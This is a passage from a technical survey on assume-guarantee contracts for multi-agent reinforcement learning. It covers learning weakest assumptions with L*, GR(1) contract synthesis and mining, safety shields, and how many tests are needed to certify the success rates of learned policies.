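A reward machine learned for one agent describes what that agent does, but not what it needs from the others. In the buttons task, A₂ and A₃ have finished their own parts once the red button goes down, so nothing in their reward machines stops them from walking away while A₁ is still crossing the red region. The original task allows this. But suppose the region closes again as soon as either of them steps off the button. A₁ then depends on both teammates staying there, so its contract must assume that they will. Verification researchers can find such assumptions automatically if they have a model of the agent and a property to check, but finding them from recordings alone is much harder.

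### The assume-guarantee rule

Let M₁ be the agent that needs the assumption, M₂ the rest of the team, and P a property that the whole team should satisfy. The notation ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ means that every system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P. The basic rule has two premises:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: M₁ together with A satisfies P.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ satisfies A without assuming anything itself.

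If both hold, M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P, because M₂ makes A true in the combined system, and any system containing M₁ in which A is true satisfies P. Rules that let both sides depend on each other need extra conditions.

The rule is also complete, as Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013) explain in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*. Whenever the team satisfies P, some assumption makes both premises true, because M₂ itself can serve as A. Using M₂ this way saves no work, though, so a useful assumption is much smaller and omits everything about M₂ that doesn't affect M₁.

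In this setting P is a safety property. It requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up in a finite sequence of events. "A₁ eventually reaches the goal" is not a safety property, because no finite sequence can violate it.

The weakest assumption A_w meets two conditions:

- **Safety:** M₁ satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy A_w.
- **Permissiveness:** any surroundings in which M₁ satisfies P also satisfy A_w.

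Together, the two conditions mean that M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P if and only if M₂ satisfies A_w. An assumption that is too loose fails the first condition, and one that is too strict fails the second. Every finite-state component has a weakest assumption for a given safety property, and a program can construct it.

### Learning the assumption with L*

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe a method in which L* tries to learn A_w and a program plays the teacher:

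1. The learner asks whether a sequence of events belongs to A_w. The program runs M₁ on that one sequence and watches for a violation of P. It answers "no" if a violation can occur and "yes" otherwise.
2. When the learner proposes an automaton A, a model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P under A. If not, it returns a sequence that A allows and that leads to a violation. The learner corrects A and tries again.
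3. If M₁ passes, the model checker tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If it does, the team satisfies P and the search ends.
4. If M₂ can perform a sequence that A forbids, the program runs M₁ on this sequence, as in step 1. If P fails, the team really does violate P, and the sequence shows how. If P holds, A was too strict, and the learner has to allow the sequence.

Steps 2 and 3 check the two premises of the rule, and they replace the equivalence query that a human teacher could hardly answer.

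The last stage of the buttons task, for example, has three events: "red" (A₂ and A₃ are both on the button), "off" (one of them steps off) and "goal". A₁ waits for red, crosses until it reaches the goal, and then ignores the others. The property P is that after the first red, nobody steps off before the goal.

L* first asks about the empty sequence and each single event. None of them violates P, so it proposes an automaton with one node that allows everything. The model checker rejects it with the counterexample red, off. The learner now also asks what happens when "off" comes next:

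| Events so far | Allowed? | Still allowed if "off" comes next? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| off | yes | yes |
| goal | yes | yes |
| red | yes | no |
| red, red | yes | yes |
| red, goal | yes | yes |
| red, off | no | no |

Some of these sequences can't happen. For example, A₁ can't reach the goal before red. The program still returns "yes", because a sequence that A₁ can't follow can't lead to a violation.

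The new automaton has two nodes. At the first, A₂ and A₃ may step on and off the button as they like. The event "red" leads to the second node, where stepping off is forbidden, and "goal" leads back to the first. (A second "red" would also lead back, but it can't occur at that point.) A₁ satisfies P under this assumption, so the result now depends on the teammates:

- If they stay on the button until A₁ reaches the goal, they satisfy the assumption. The proof is complete.
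- If they leave as soon as the button goes down, they can perform red, off. A₁ is still crossing, so this is a real violation.
- If they wait for the goal and then step on and off the button again, they can perform red, goal, red, off. The automaton forbids this sequence, but A₁ has already finished and P holds. The learner adds a third node, which "goal" leads to and where anything is allowed.

The three-node automaton is the weakest assumption, A_w. With the first team, the learner stops earlier, at an assumption stricter than necessary but sufficient for the proof. The learned automaton never has more nodes than A_w, and the search always ends, because reaching A_w would be enough to decide whether the property holds.

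The assumption only forbids certain behavior, so teammates who never go near the red button also satisfy it. In that case, P holds because A₁ never starts to cross.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair*, by Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues (2022), uses real violations to repair M₂ instead of just reporting them. In one example, M₂ sends a password to a program that doubles it, and a password of 2⁶³ causes an overflow. The method adds the condition that the password is below 2⁶³ and proves the repaired system correct. Most test systems needed two to five rounds. Because these programs contain numerical variables, a finite automaton can't always express the weakest assumption, but the method still terminates whenever the original system satisfies P.

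Probabilistic systems need a different learner. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) drops membership queries because they would require the learner to guess the probabilities.

### When the other component is a neural network

If a trained teammate is a neural network too large for a model checker, nobody can verify that M₂ satisfies A. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. M₂ is the camera and the network, and M₁ is the controller and a model of the plane's movement. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned by more than 35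 degrees.

Their program builds the weakest assumption directly, without L*. It starts from the errors that M₁ can reach and works backwards to find the estimates that would make an error possible. The method needs no model of the network or the camera. With nine possible estimates, M₁ has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 303 possible estimates, M₁ has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, which took 82 seconds to compute.

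The assumption also allows some inaccurate estimates. In one situation where the plane is well off the centre line and sharply turned, three of the nine estimates are safe. Two of these are wrong, but they lead the controller to give the same steering command as the correct estimate.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use the assumption as a monitor that checks the network's estimates while the plane moves. The monitor doesn't have access to the plane's true position, and having fewer observable events makes the weakest assumption stricter. The same would happen in the buttons task if A₂ and A₃ couldn't observe the goal event. They would have to stay on the red button forever because they couldn't tell when A₁ had finished.

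To estimate how often the monitor would raise an alarm, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. The probability of an alarm approached 1 as runs got longer, for both a more accurate network and a less accurate one. An alarm means that the estimates no longer guarantee the plane's safety, though the plane may still be on the taxiway. A monitor that interrupts almost every long run would therefore be of limited use without a sensible fallback.

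Later work keeps this division into components but often uses probabilities instead of proofs. *ScenicProver* (2025), for example, defines the probability that a system's runs satisfy a contract. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that contracts are not enough if information changes meaning as it passes between components. If A₂'s sensor reports that A₂ is on the button when it is actually beside it, the region can close on A₁ even though every proof about "red" and "off" is correct.

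### Contracts about what keeps happening

To require that teammates actually do something, a contract needs more than a list of forbidden sequences. Many researchers use GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract has the form

(φ_init ∧ □φ_inv ∧ □◇J₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇J_m) → (ψ_init ∧ □ψ_inv ∧ □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇G_k).

The left side is the assumption and the right side is the guarantee. Each has three parts: a condition on the start (φ_init or ψ_init), a condition that always holds (□), and conditions that hold infinitely often (□◇). If the buttons task restarts after every success, a simple contract for A₁ is □◇red → □◇goal. Under this contract, teammates who stand still violate the assumption.

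Building a controller that fulfils a contract in the restricted form takes time polynomial in the number of states, whereas for unrestricted temporal logic the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The number of states can still be exponential in the number of variables.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, October 2026) shows how to compute the composition and quotient of such contracts. Composition combines the contracts of two connected components into one for the pair. The quotient takes a contract for the whole system and one for an existing component, and derives what a missing component has to do. It plays a similar role to the weakest assumption but also covers events that must keep happening.

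Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A supervisor sets a speed u based on the distance d to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows the command to within 0.5 metres per second. The target contract limits the vehicle's speed one second later to d − 1, so that at least a metre remains. The quotient requires the supervisor to keep u ≤ d − 1.5, which leaves room for the vehicle's error, and to command at least 2 metres per second repeatedly while the road is clear.

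Composing the two components' contracts revealed an assumption that was in neither of them, that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away when there is no warning. Between 15 and 20 metres, the supervisor could command a speed below 2 metres per second, which is too slow for the vehicle's "moving" mode. Computing the quotient and a composition that also included a third component, which predicts the remaining distance, took a median of 0.93 seconds in total.

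Both operations have to remove variables that the user of the final contract doesn't see, and the exact result may not fit the GR(1) form. Take the condition "if p keeps recurring, then p and s keep recurring together". If it has to hold however p behaves, then s must hold permanently from some point on, which GR(1) can't express. Narter and colleagues therefore accept approximations in which the requirements may be too strict and the guarantees too weak. In random tests, the requirements were never too weak and the guarantees never too strong. On nontrivial problems, the requirements were exact in 35.3% of cases and the guarantees in 78.6%. Computation time grows quickly as more variables are removed. In one family of problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than ten minutes.

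The designers wrote all the original contracts in this example. The method can derive a missing contract from the others, but it doesn't learn any contracts from behaviour.

### What successful runs leave open

Suppose we have only recordings of successful teams, with no model of A₁ and no stated property. Two runs of the last stage might be (red, goal, off) and (off, red, goal, off). A one-node automaton that allows everything fits both runs, and so does a five-node automaton that allows only these runs and their beginnings.

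The first automaton is too loose because it lets A₂ leave while A₁ is crossing. The second is too strict because it rejects teammates who step off twice before they stand on the button together. Another successful run can show that the strict automaton must allow more, but no number of successful runs can rule out the loose one, because an automaton that allows everything fits every run.

Preferring small automata worked well for reward machines when there were rewards to match, but here it leads to the loose answer, while preferring automata that allow as few sequences as possible leads to the strict one. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) combines the two preferences to avoid both extremes.

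In the example, this helps, but several automata still fit with a limit of two nodes, and the preference for allowing less doesn't single one out. One forbids stepping off between red and the goal, which is the right assumption. Another allows "red" and "off" in any order until the goal and only "off" after it, so A₂ could still leave too early. Neither is stricter, because each allows some sequences that the other forbids. Raising the limit to five nodes brings back the automaton that has only memorised the two runs.

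One failed run with the sequence "red", "off" would rule out both the one-node automaton and the two-node automaton that allows "red" and "off" in any order. If a model of A₁ and the property P are available, a program can run A₁ on this sequence and check P, as in a membership query, so nobody has to record the failure. Successful demonstrations don't include the failure or supply a model of A₁.

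The recordings also include the teammates' habits, some of which A₁ may not need. If A₂ and A₃ always step off the button after the goal, a strict learner may turn this into a requirement, even though A₁ doesn't need it.

### Mining contracts from good and bad runs

Most methods for learning temporal formulas therefore require both positive and negative examples. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) gives the usual definition, in which a formula is consistent with the data if every positive example satisfies it and no negative example does. The learner looks for the smallest consistent formula. Such a formula doesn't identify which part is the assumption and which is the guarantee.

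The best-documented method that separates them is GR1MINE, which Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*. The user supplies positive and negative runs and states which variables belong to the agent and which to its surroundings. Each run consists of a beginning and a loop that repeats for ever, so that the program can check conditions of the form "again and again". The search works as follows:

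1. Start with the simplest conditions, each a single variable or its negation.
2. Choose how many recurring conditions to put on each side of the contract, and whether to include conditions on the start and conditions that always hold. Try small contracts first.
3. Ask a SAT solver to fill in the conditions. In every positive run, either some assumption must fail or all the guarantees must hold. In every negative run, all the assumptions must hold and at least one guarantee must fail.
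4. If there is no solution, try the next combination. When the combinations run out, allow longer conditions.

The program returns the first contract that fits. Kouteili and colleagues tested it on 120 existing specifications, 60 of them in GR(1) form. For each one they generated 20 positive and 20 negative runs of six steps and set a limit of three minutes. They compared it with ATLAS, a more general tool:

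| Method | GR(1) specifications solved | Other specifications solved | Results that a controller can fulfil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1MINE | 60 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 98 of 98 |
| ATLAS, any temporal formula | 33 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 39 of 51 |
| ATLAS, restricted to GR(1) | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 23 of 23 |

The last column shows why the division of variables matters. In one test, unrestricted ATLAS returned the formula "request line 16 eventually goes high". That formula separated the good runs from the bad ones, but the request comes from outside, so no controller can make it happen. GR1MINE can use such a condition only as an assumption.

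"Solved" means the contract separates the 40 runs. Kouteili and colleagues don't report how often the contract matches the specification that generated the runs, and many contracts may separate so few short runs. The high success rate is good evidence that the search is fast, but it doesn't show that the learned assumptions are right.

GR1MINE's division of variables also limits its recurring assumptions to the surroundings. It can therefore learn "red keeps happening" but not the assumption A₁ needs, "whenever A₁ presses yellow, red follows", unless the data include an extra variable marking a yellow press that red has not yet followed. The simpler assumption again produces the contract that A₁ can fulfil by doing nothing.

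GR1MINE can learn almost nothing from successful demonstrations alone. It also needs negative runs in which A₁ fails even though its teammates did what was required of them. Without these, any contract that holds in all the recorded runs is a solution, and GR1MINE returns the first such contract it tries.

### Assumptions about continuous signals

Robots and vehicles often produce continuous measurements instead of named events. Signal temporal logic describes these measurements with numerical thresholds and time limits, for instance "the throttle stays below 40 for the next ten seconds". *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) learns such assumptions for a component that can be simulated. The method feeds the component random inputs and labels each input good or bad, depending on whether the output meets a given requirement.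 It then tries formulas from short to long and fits their thresholds with a decision tree. Once a formula is accurate enough, a search tool looks for an input that satisfies it but still produces a bad output. The method adds any such input to the bad examples.

In a simulated automatic transmission, the engine was required to stay at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car at or below 120 miles per hour. From 300 training examples, the program took 28 seconds to learn a formula that says the throttle has to stay below about 40.4 during a certain period. The formula correctly classified 98% of another 300 examples.

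Another test produced an assumption that was too strict. The component misbehaved if a second input fell below zero within three seconds of the first. The program learned to forbid this for five seconds, yet it classified all the training and test examples correctly. Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that the examples included no gaps between three and five seconds.

The search for bad inputs couldn't have corrected this mistake, because it finds only inputs that the assumption wrongly allows. The L* method also compares the assumption with M₂'s actual behavior, and loosens the assumption if it forbids something harmless that M₂ does. A learner for continuous signals would need to check the inputs it has excluded in a similar way.

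Other methods relax some of these requirements. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) learns conditions that relate several signals to each other, and the engineers who developed a microsatellite helped evaluate the results. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) learns from a fixed set of recordings without a simulator, but it still works by separating two classes of behaviour.

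### When a run breaks an assumption

Successful runs are more useful when a contract already exists, because they can show that its assumption is too strict. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start with a contract and a run that breaks its assumption, and look for a weaker assumption that allows the run.

In one example, an arbiter gives two devices access to a shared connection. Its contract assumes that the arbiter is always active. It guarantees that every request eventually succeeds, that the devices never have access at the same time, and that neither has access while the arbiter is inactive. If a run begins with the arbiter inactive, the assumption is false and the contract no longer guarantees anything.

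An earlier repair method deleted the assumption altogether. Since the arbiter might then stay inactive for ever, it also had to delete the guarantee about access during inactivity. Georgescu and colleagues point out two replacements that keep all the guarantees:

- The arbiter is active whenever a device has access.
- The arbiter is active again and again.

They also define which repairs to prefer, such as those that preserve more of the original contract. In all five case studies, the method found repairs that kept every guarantee.

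The run gives no reason to prefer either replacement. Only the second requires the arbiter to become active again after every interruption, and a recording that starts with the arbiter inactive doesn't show whether the arbiter will always do so.

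## What do contracts guarantee when the agents' policies are learned?

Once someone has written or computed a contract, the agents still have to learn policies that fulfil it. A trained policy usually succeeds only some of the time, and testing can only estimate how often. The agents' dependence on each other may also be circular, with each fulfilling its contract only if the others fulfil theirs.

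### When agents rely on each other

Suppose two agents carry a table, and each guarantees to hold up its end provided the other does. Let M₁ and M₂ be the agents and P₁ and P₂ their guarantees. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. ⟨P₂⟩ M₁ ⟨P₁⟩: agent 1 satisfies P₁ if P₂ holds.
2. ⟨P₁⟩ M₂ ⟨P₂⟩: agent 2 satisfies P₂ if P₁ holds.
3. Therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies both P₁ and P₂.

This rule is unsound. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives a small counterexample in which both components can do anything and P₁ and P₂ are the same property P. Each component satisfies P if P is assumed, so both premises are true, but nothing ensures that P holds.

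The reasoning becomes sound if each guarantee depends only on what has happened so far, as in the induction over time for the traffic lights. If both agents start by holding the table, and each keeps holding it as long as the other has done so up to that point, neither can be the first to let go.

Guarantees that something will eventually happen are harder to handle. Suppose each agent guarantees to lift its end eventually if the other eventually does. If neither ever lifts, both assumptions are false, so both contracts hold. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces the problem to assumptions about the future that can all fail at once.

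A theorem by McMillan allows some circular arguments of this kind for properties of the form "always p", where p can itself be a promise, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The user has to prove that no p in the circle can be the first to fail. In the table example, this proof fails at the first step because at least one agent would have to lift without relying on the other.

### Blocking unsafe actions

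*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Adalat and colleagues, uses only safety properties, which avoids promises about the future. It enforces them with shields, which remove unsafe actions before an agent chooses one. The guarantee therefore holds from the start of training, however badly the agents behave.

A small example shows why shields need contracts. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is both choosing 1. The team gets the highest reward when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. A shield that allows an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does must forbid both agents from choosing 1, so the team loses its best option. If the contract requires agent 2 to always choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow either action.

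Because each agent relies on all the others' obligations, a program checks the whole circle at once:

1. Check that the obligations together imply the team's safety requirement.
2. Turn each obligation into an automaton that enters a bad node when the agent violates it.
3. List all combinations of an environment state and a node of each automaton, and remove those with a bad node.
4. For each remaining combination, look for a non-empty set of allowed actions for each agent such that every joint choice from these sets, with every possible random outcome, leads to a combination still on the list. If there are no such sets, remove the combination.
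5. Repeat step 4 until nothing more can be removed. The program certifies the contract if the starting combination is still on the list.

The agents can then choose freely from their allowed sets without communicating. They start on the list and every allowed choice keeps them on it, so by induction they never violate an obligation.

One test resembles the buttons task with a region that closes again. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. Without a contract, a safe shield must keep the runner out of the doorways, because either holder might leave. The certified contract requires both holders to stay on their plates until the team reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

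Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, with three runs of a million steps each. In three of the tasks, no set of ordinary shields could enforce the full safety requirement. In the other three, contract shields earned more reward than ordinary shields and approached the performance of a shielded central learner. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time to find contracts.

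The program finds contracts by combining short formulas. It tried up to 12,001 combinations per task and certified at most 390. During training, the team tries certified contracts and favours those that have recently earned the most reward, switching only between episodes. The best safe policy remains available if at least one certified contract allows it, but there is no proof that the team will settle on that contract.

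The search starts from events that a designer has already defined, and some of these are close to what the search is meant to find. For example, one label in a warehouse task records whether a robot has given way to another carrying a requested shelf. In the task with the doors, the program considered only two contracts. The method also needs an exact finite model of everything that affects safety, and each agent must be able to work out its own allowed actions from what it observes.

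Shields can stop a holder from leaving its plate, but they can't guarantee that the runner ever reaches the goal. They also can't enforce an obligation that a random event might break. If a slip could push a holder off its plate, the program would reject the contract, even if such slips were rare. In such environments, a contract has to allow some probability of failure.

### Training against the worst allowed behaviour

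Kazemi and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that all the agents succeed. Each agent's task is a finite automaton, and an agent earns its reward when the automata reach their accepting nodes. At each step, an agent receives its neighbours' labels but not their exact states. In the traffic task, a label shows only whether a neighbouring junction has fewer than 10 cars waiting, between 10 and 20, or more than 20.

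With so little communication, finding the best policies is undecidable for tasks without a time limit and NP-hard for tasks with one. Kazemi and colleagues therefore look for policies that work in the worst case. They train agent 1 in a game against an opponent who controls agent 2:

1. The opponent picks a label that agent 2's automaton allows.
2. Agent 1 sees the label and chooses an action.
3. The opponent picks agent 2's exact state from those with that label.

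Let v₁(n) be the probability that agent 1 can secure with n steps left. It depends on agent 1's state s₁ and on the nodes q₁ and q₂ of the two automata. It is 1 once both automata have accepted and 0 if time runs out first. Otherwise,

v₁(n + 1; s₁, q₁, q₂) = min over ℓ, max over a, min over s₂ of Σ P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a, s₂) · v₁(n; s₁′, q₁′, q₂′),

where ℓ is the label, a is agent 1's action, s₂ is a state with label ℓ, and the sum runs over agent 1's next states s₁′. Agent 2 plays the mirror-image game, which gives v₂. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the probability of joint success is at least v₁ · v₂. Given the current states and actions, the two agents move independently, which is why the bound is a product. Assuming the worst about the other agent can only lower each factor.

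The bound also applies to larger networks. If each of nine junctions can achieve a success probability of 0.99, the whole network succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91.

The minimax-Q algorithm learns these values by playing both sides. It updates each action value using the best next action for the agent when it is the agent's turn and the worst for the agent when it is the opponent's. It converges to the true value of the game if it keeps a table of values, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and uses suitable learning rates.

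Two of the tests were larger than the grid on which two agents swap places. In the first, sixteen rooms in a ring had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and reach 21 to 22 degrees at some point. Kazemi and colleagues trained one policy in ten minutes and reused it in every room, since the rooms were identical. In the second, nine junctions had to keep every queue at 20 cars or fewer for 100 steps. Training took 100 minutes and used the symmetry of the traffic network in a similar way. Both tests used neural networks instead of tables, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. The success rates in the plots are estimates from 1,000 simulated runs, not values of the lower bound.

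Kazemi and colleagues also state a bound for tasks without a time limit, which takes the worst case only over neighbours who eventually finish their own tasks. This bound is too strong because each agent's guarantee can depend on the other eventually finishing, which makes the reasoning circular. Suppose each of the two agents with the table has a 10% chance of lifting its end at the first step, and after that lifts only once the other has. Each agent is certain to lift if the other eventually does, so the stated lower bound on joint success is 1 × 1 = 1. But if neither lifts at the first step, neither ever will, so the true probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

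The game avoids this error because the opponent can make agent 2 stand still forever. But the bound is then 0 unless agent 1 has a model of agent 2 that rules this out. The method is better suited to requirements such as short queues, because the opponent can't choose an overly long queue if the automaton has no transition for it.

Circular assumptions are harmless when agents can't affect each other's success. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024) study two agents that move independently but share a reward. Each agent meets its own requirement with probability at least 1 − δᵢ, whatever its partner does, so both meet theirs with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Each agent uses the assumption about its partner only to get a better lower bound on the shared reward. The method computes policies from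 known transition probabilities and involves no learning.

### One contract per event

Klukas and Neary avoid circularity by having the team attempt one event at a time while the agents not involved in it stay idle. In their running example, Chess-Maze, a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess. The pieces press coloured plates to open gates, and the team succeeds when the king reaches a throne.

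On one route, the team has to press the yellow plate twice. At first only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. Later the rook should press it while the knight stands on the blue plate. Projection treats every yellow press the same way, so the rook would have to track both. Klukas and Neary instead index each event by the node where it occurs, which makes the two presses separate events that can be assigned to different agents.

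Each indexed event gets its own automaton with three nodes:

- **Armed:** the team may still need the event later.
- **Active:** the team is at the node where the event can occur.
- **Resolved:** the team can no longer reach that node.

In the buttons task, for example, three of the events have these automata:

| Event | Armed at | Active at | Resolved at |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow at u_I | – | u_I | u₁ to u₇ |
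| green at u₁ | u_I | u₁ | u₂ to u₇ |
| goal at u₆ | u_I to u₅ | u₆ | u₇ |

Each automaton tracks only its own event and those that change its status. The automaton for green, for example, tracks only yellow and green.

Klukas and Neary prove that the parallel composition of these automata is isomorphic to the team's automaton. This means that the reachable nodes of the two match one to one, with the same start, transitions and final nodes, a stronger condition than bisimilarity. The proof describes each node of the team's automaton by the list of statuses that all the events have there:

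1. No two nodes have the same list. Every node except the last has at least one outgoing event, and that event is active only there.
2. If the team's automaton can take an event, so can the composition. The automata that track the event change their status, and for the others the status stays the same.
3. If the composition can take an event, that event must be active. The team must therefore be at the one node where its automaton can take the event too.

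With projection, the designer must choose event sets and then check whether the division works. Here a valid division exists whenever the team's automaton is deterministic and has a single end node reachable from every other node. This rules out the flood task as originally written, because its unsafe node is a dead end. If the designer removes that node, the construction works, but the automaton for powering the generator has to track whether the pipe is closed. The agent with the generator must therefore receive this information, the same requirement that made the original division fail.

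To meet a contract, an agent's policy must reach the minimum success probability for its event from every state in which the team might enter the node:

p = inf over s⁰ of Pr(the event occurs within the time limit | start at s⁰).

Because this is a worst case, the team's success probability is at least the product of the minimums along its route, even if the agents' failures are related. This also means any agent that meets the contract can take over the event without affecting the rest of the proof.

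Nobody knows in advance which agent can do what, so training and assignment alternate. An optimiser chooses a route, assigns an agent to each event and sets the required success probabilities close to what the current policies achieve. The agents furthest below their requirements then train for a while, the program re-estimates their success rates, and the optimiser chooses again.

In Chess-Maze, the optimiser first assigned the early yellow press to the king. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded in 1% of tests of that press and 55% of tests of the final walk to the throne, so the team switched to another route. On that route, the agents first assigned to two of the presses never succeeded in testing, and the knight took over both. After 2.75 million steps, the team had a route of six events, each with an estimated success rate between 0.98 and 1. The trained team completed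 the maze in the one run that Klukas and Neary report.

They also compared the method with three others, including LOTaD, on three tasks: a version of the buttons task, a task with four buttons, and a cooperative kitchen task. The method's team of agents succeeded in 100% of the final tests on every task, with five random seeds per task. The other methods' training loops took about 7 to 11 times as long to run. On the buttons task, the median time was 1.1 seconds for this method and more than 10 seconds for the others.

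The timing figures come from short runs with three seeds and don't measure how long each method takes to reach a given success rate. The new method stored its action values in tables while the others trained neural networks, which probably explains part of the difference. Its episodes were sometimes longer because its agents never work at the same time. A designer also has to supply the team's automaton and the labels.

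### How many tests does a guarantee need?

In Chess-Maze, the required success probabilities were between 0.97 and 1. Over six events in a row at 0.97, the team succeeds with probability at least 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83, but only if each policy meets that requirement. Klukas and Neary estimate the policies' success probabilities from 128 test episodes each and note that these estimates are not certified lower bounds.

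By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the success rate observed over n independent test runs, or rollouts, exceeds the true rate by at least ε is at most exp(−2nε²). A margin of 0.02 at 95% confidence therefore requires n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.02²), or about 3,745 rollouts. If a policy succeeds in 99% of them, the lower bound on its true success rate is 0.97. With only 128 rollouts, the margin is 0.108, so even a perfect score gives a lower bound of 0.89.

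This calculation covers one event from one starting state. Covering more at the same overall confidence requires a stricter test for each case:

| What the guarantee covers | Rollouts for each case | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One event, one starting state | 3,745 | 3,745 |
| Six events, one starting state each | 5,985 | 35,910 |
| One event, 100 starting states | 9,502 | 950,200 |

Choosing the starting states at random doesn't solve the problem, because it measures the average success rate and the contract's guarantee is defined by the worst case. Suppose an agent always succeeds from 99 of its 100 possible starting cells and always fails from the other one. Its average success rate is 0.99, but its worst-case probability of success is 0. A test with 128 random starts has a 28% chance of missing the bad cell and giving the agent a perfect score. On a small grid with known transition probabilities,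 a program could calculate the worst case exactly, but this becomes impractical for larger environments.

Testing the whole team from its usual starting state avoids the problem of entry states. Klukas and Neary ran 50 final tests for each trained team. If a team succeeds in all 50, the exact lower bound on its probability of success is 0.94 at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the team tested, so replacing one agent means testing the team again.

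### Combining tests with proofs

*ScenicProver* presents a tool that combines test results for separate components. Its contracts refer to a probability distribution over situations, such as different weather and traffic, so they concern the average success rate over that distribution instead of the worst case. A user can support each contract in three ways:

- **Tests:** the tool runs a fixed number of independent simulations and calculates an exact lower bound, called a Clopper–Pearson bound. This is tighter than Hoeffding's when success rates are high. For 128 successes out of 128, it is 0.977 at 95% confidence.
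- **Proofs:** if the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof of the contract, its probability is 1.
- **Assumptions:** the user can enter a probability and a confidence level from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's specification.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This is the same lower bound as for a team of two under projection. If the evidence for each contract is independent, the confidence level for the combined bound is the product of the two contracts' confidence levels.

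The tool can also save tests by using a proof for some situations and testing only the rest. In one case study, a car brakes automatically using the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The manufacturers' specifications cover both sensors in 35% of the simulated situations, so the tool doesn't need to test those.

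After eight hours of simulation, this approach gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability of keeping a safe distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system, both at 99.8% confidence. In a second case study, a drone had to fly along a wall in the wind. Proofs covered 53% of situations, and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. These results depend on the sensor specifications being right and on the simulator matching reality.

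The components in these studies are parts of a single vehicle. The same rules could apply to a team, but test results for one agent may stop being valid when a teammate changes. The rule for combining contracts requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs, and this distribution depends on how every agent behaves. If a new A₂ presses the red button much later than the old one, A₁ may start crossing from cells that were rare in its tests. Klukas and Neary's worst-case contracts would still hold if the starting states they cover included those cells.

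## Can a team's demonstrations reveal both its task and its contracts?

Recordings of a successful team reveal much more about its task than about its contracts. No published method seems to recover both. Shehab and colleagues learn a reward machine from one agent's behaviour, and GR1MINE learns a contract from runs already sorted into good and bad. Any reasoning here that joins these two lines of work is unpublished and untested unless a source is named.

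One way to state the joint problem is as follows. The data are recordings of every agent's states, actions and events, without rewards. The learner has to find a team reward machine R and a contract (Aᵢ, Gᵢ) for each agent i such that:

1. Optimal behaviour under R matches the recorded behaviour.
2. Agent i meets Gᵢ whenever its surroundings meet Aᵢ, including in situations that never occurred in the recordings.
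3. The other agents' guarantees make each Aᵢ true, without a circular argument.
4. All the guarantees together complete the task that R describes.

The closest published work is *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations*, which infers both reward functions and constraints from several agents' demonstrations. An outer optimisation estimates the rewards, while an inner one finds the constraints and policies. The demonstrations arrive over time, and the learners provably reach agreement by communicating occasionally. The method does not produce a reward machine, and its constraints are not contracts because they limit what agents do without specifying which agent relies on which.

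*Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) first learns how each agent would act alone, then computes how the agents adjust to each other. It produces policies, so a person would still have to work out the task from them. *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* (2016) infers temporal formulas about how many members of a group are doing something. Such a formula could express that two agents are on the red button, but not that A₁ needs them there.

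### An event missing from the record

By the single-agent lemma, two histories lead to different nodes if the agent acts differently after them in the same state. This holds only if the recorded history determines the node.

In the buttons task, A₃ waits at the edge of the green region until A₂ presses the green button. Suppose A₃'s record contains its position, its own steps on and off the red button, and the red event, but not the green one. While A₃ waits, its recorded history is empty before and after the green press, but its behaviour changes.

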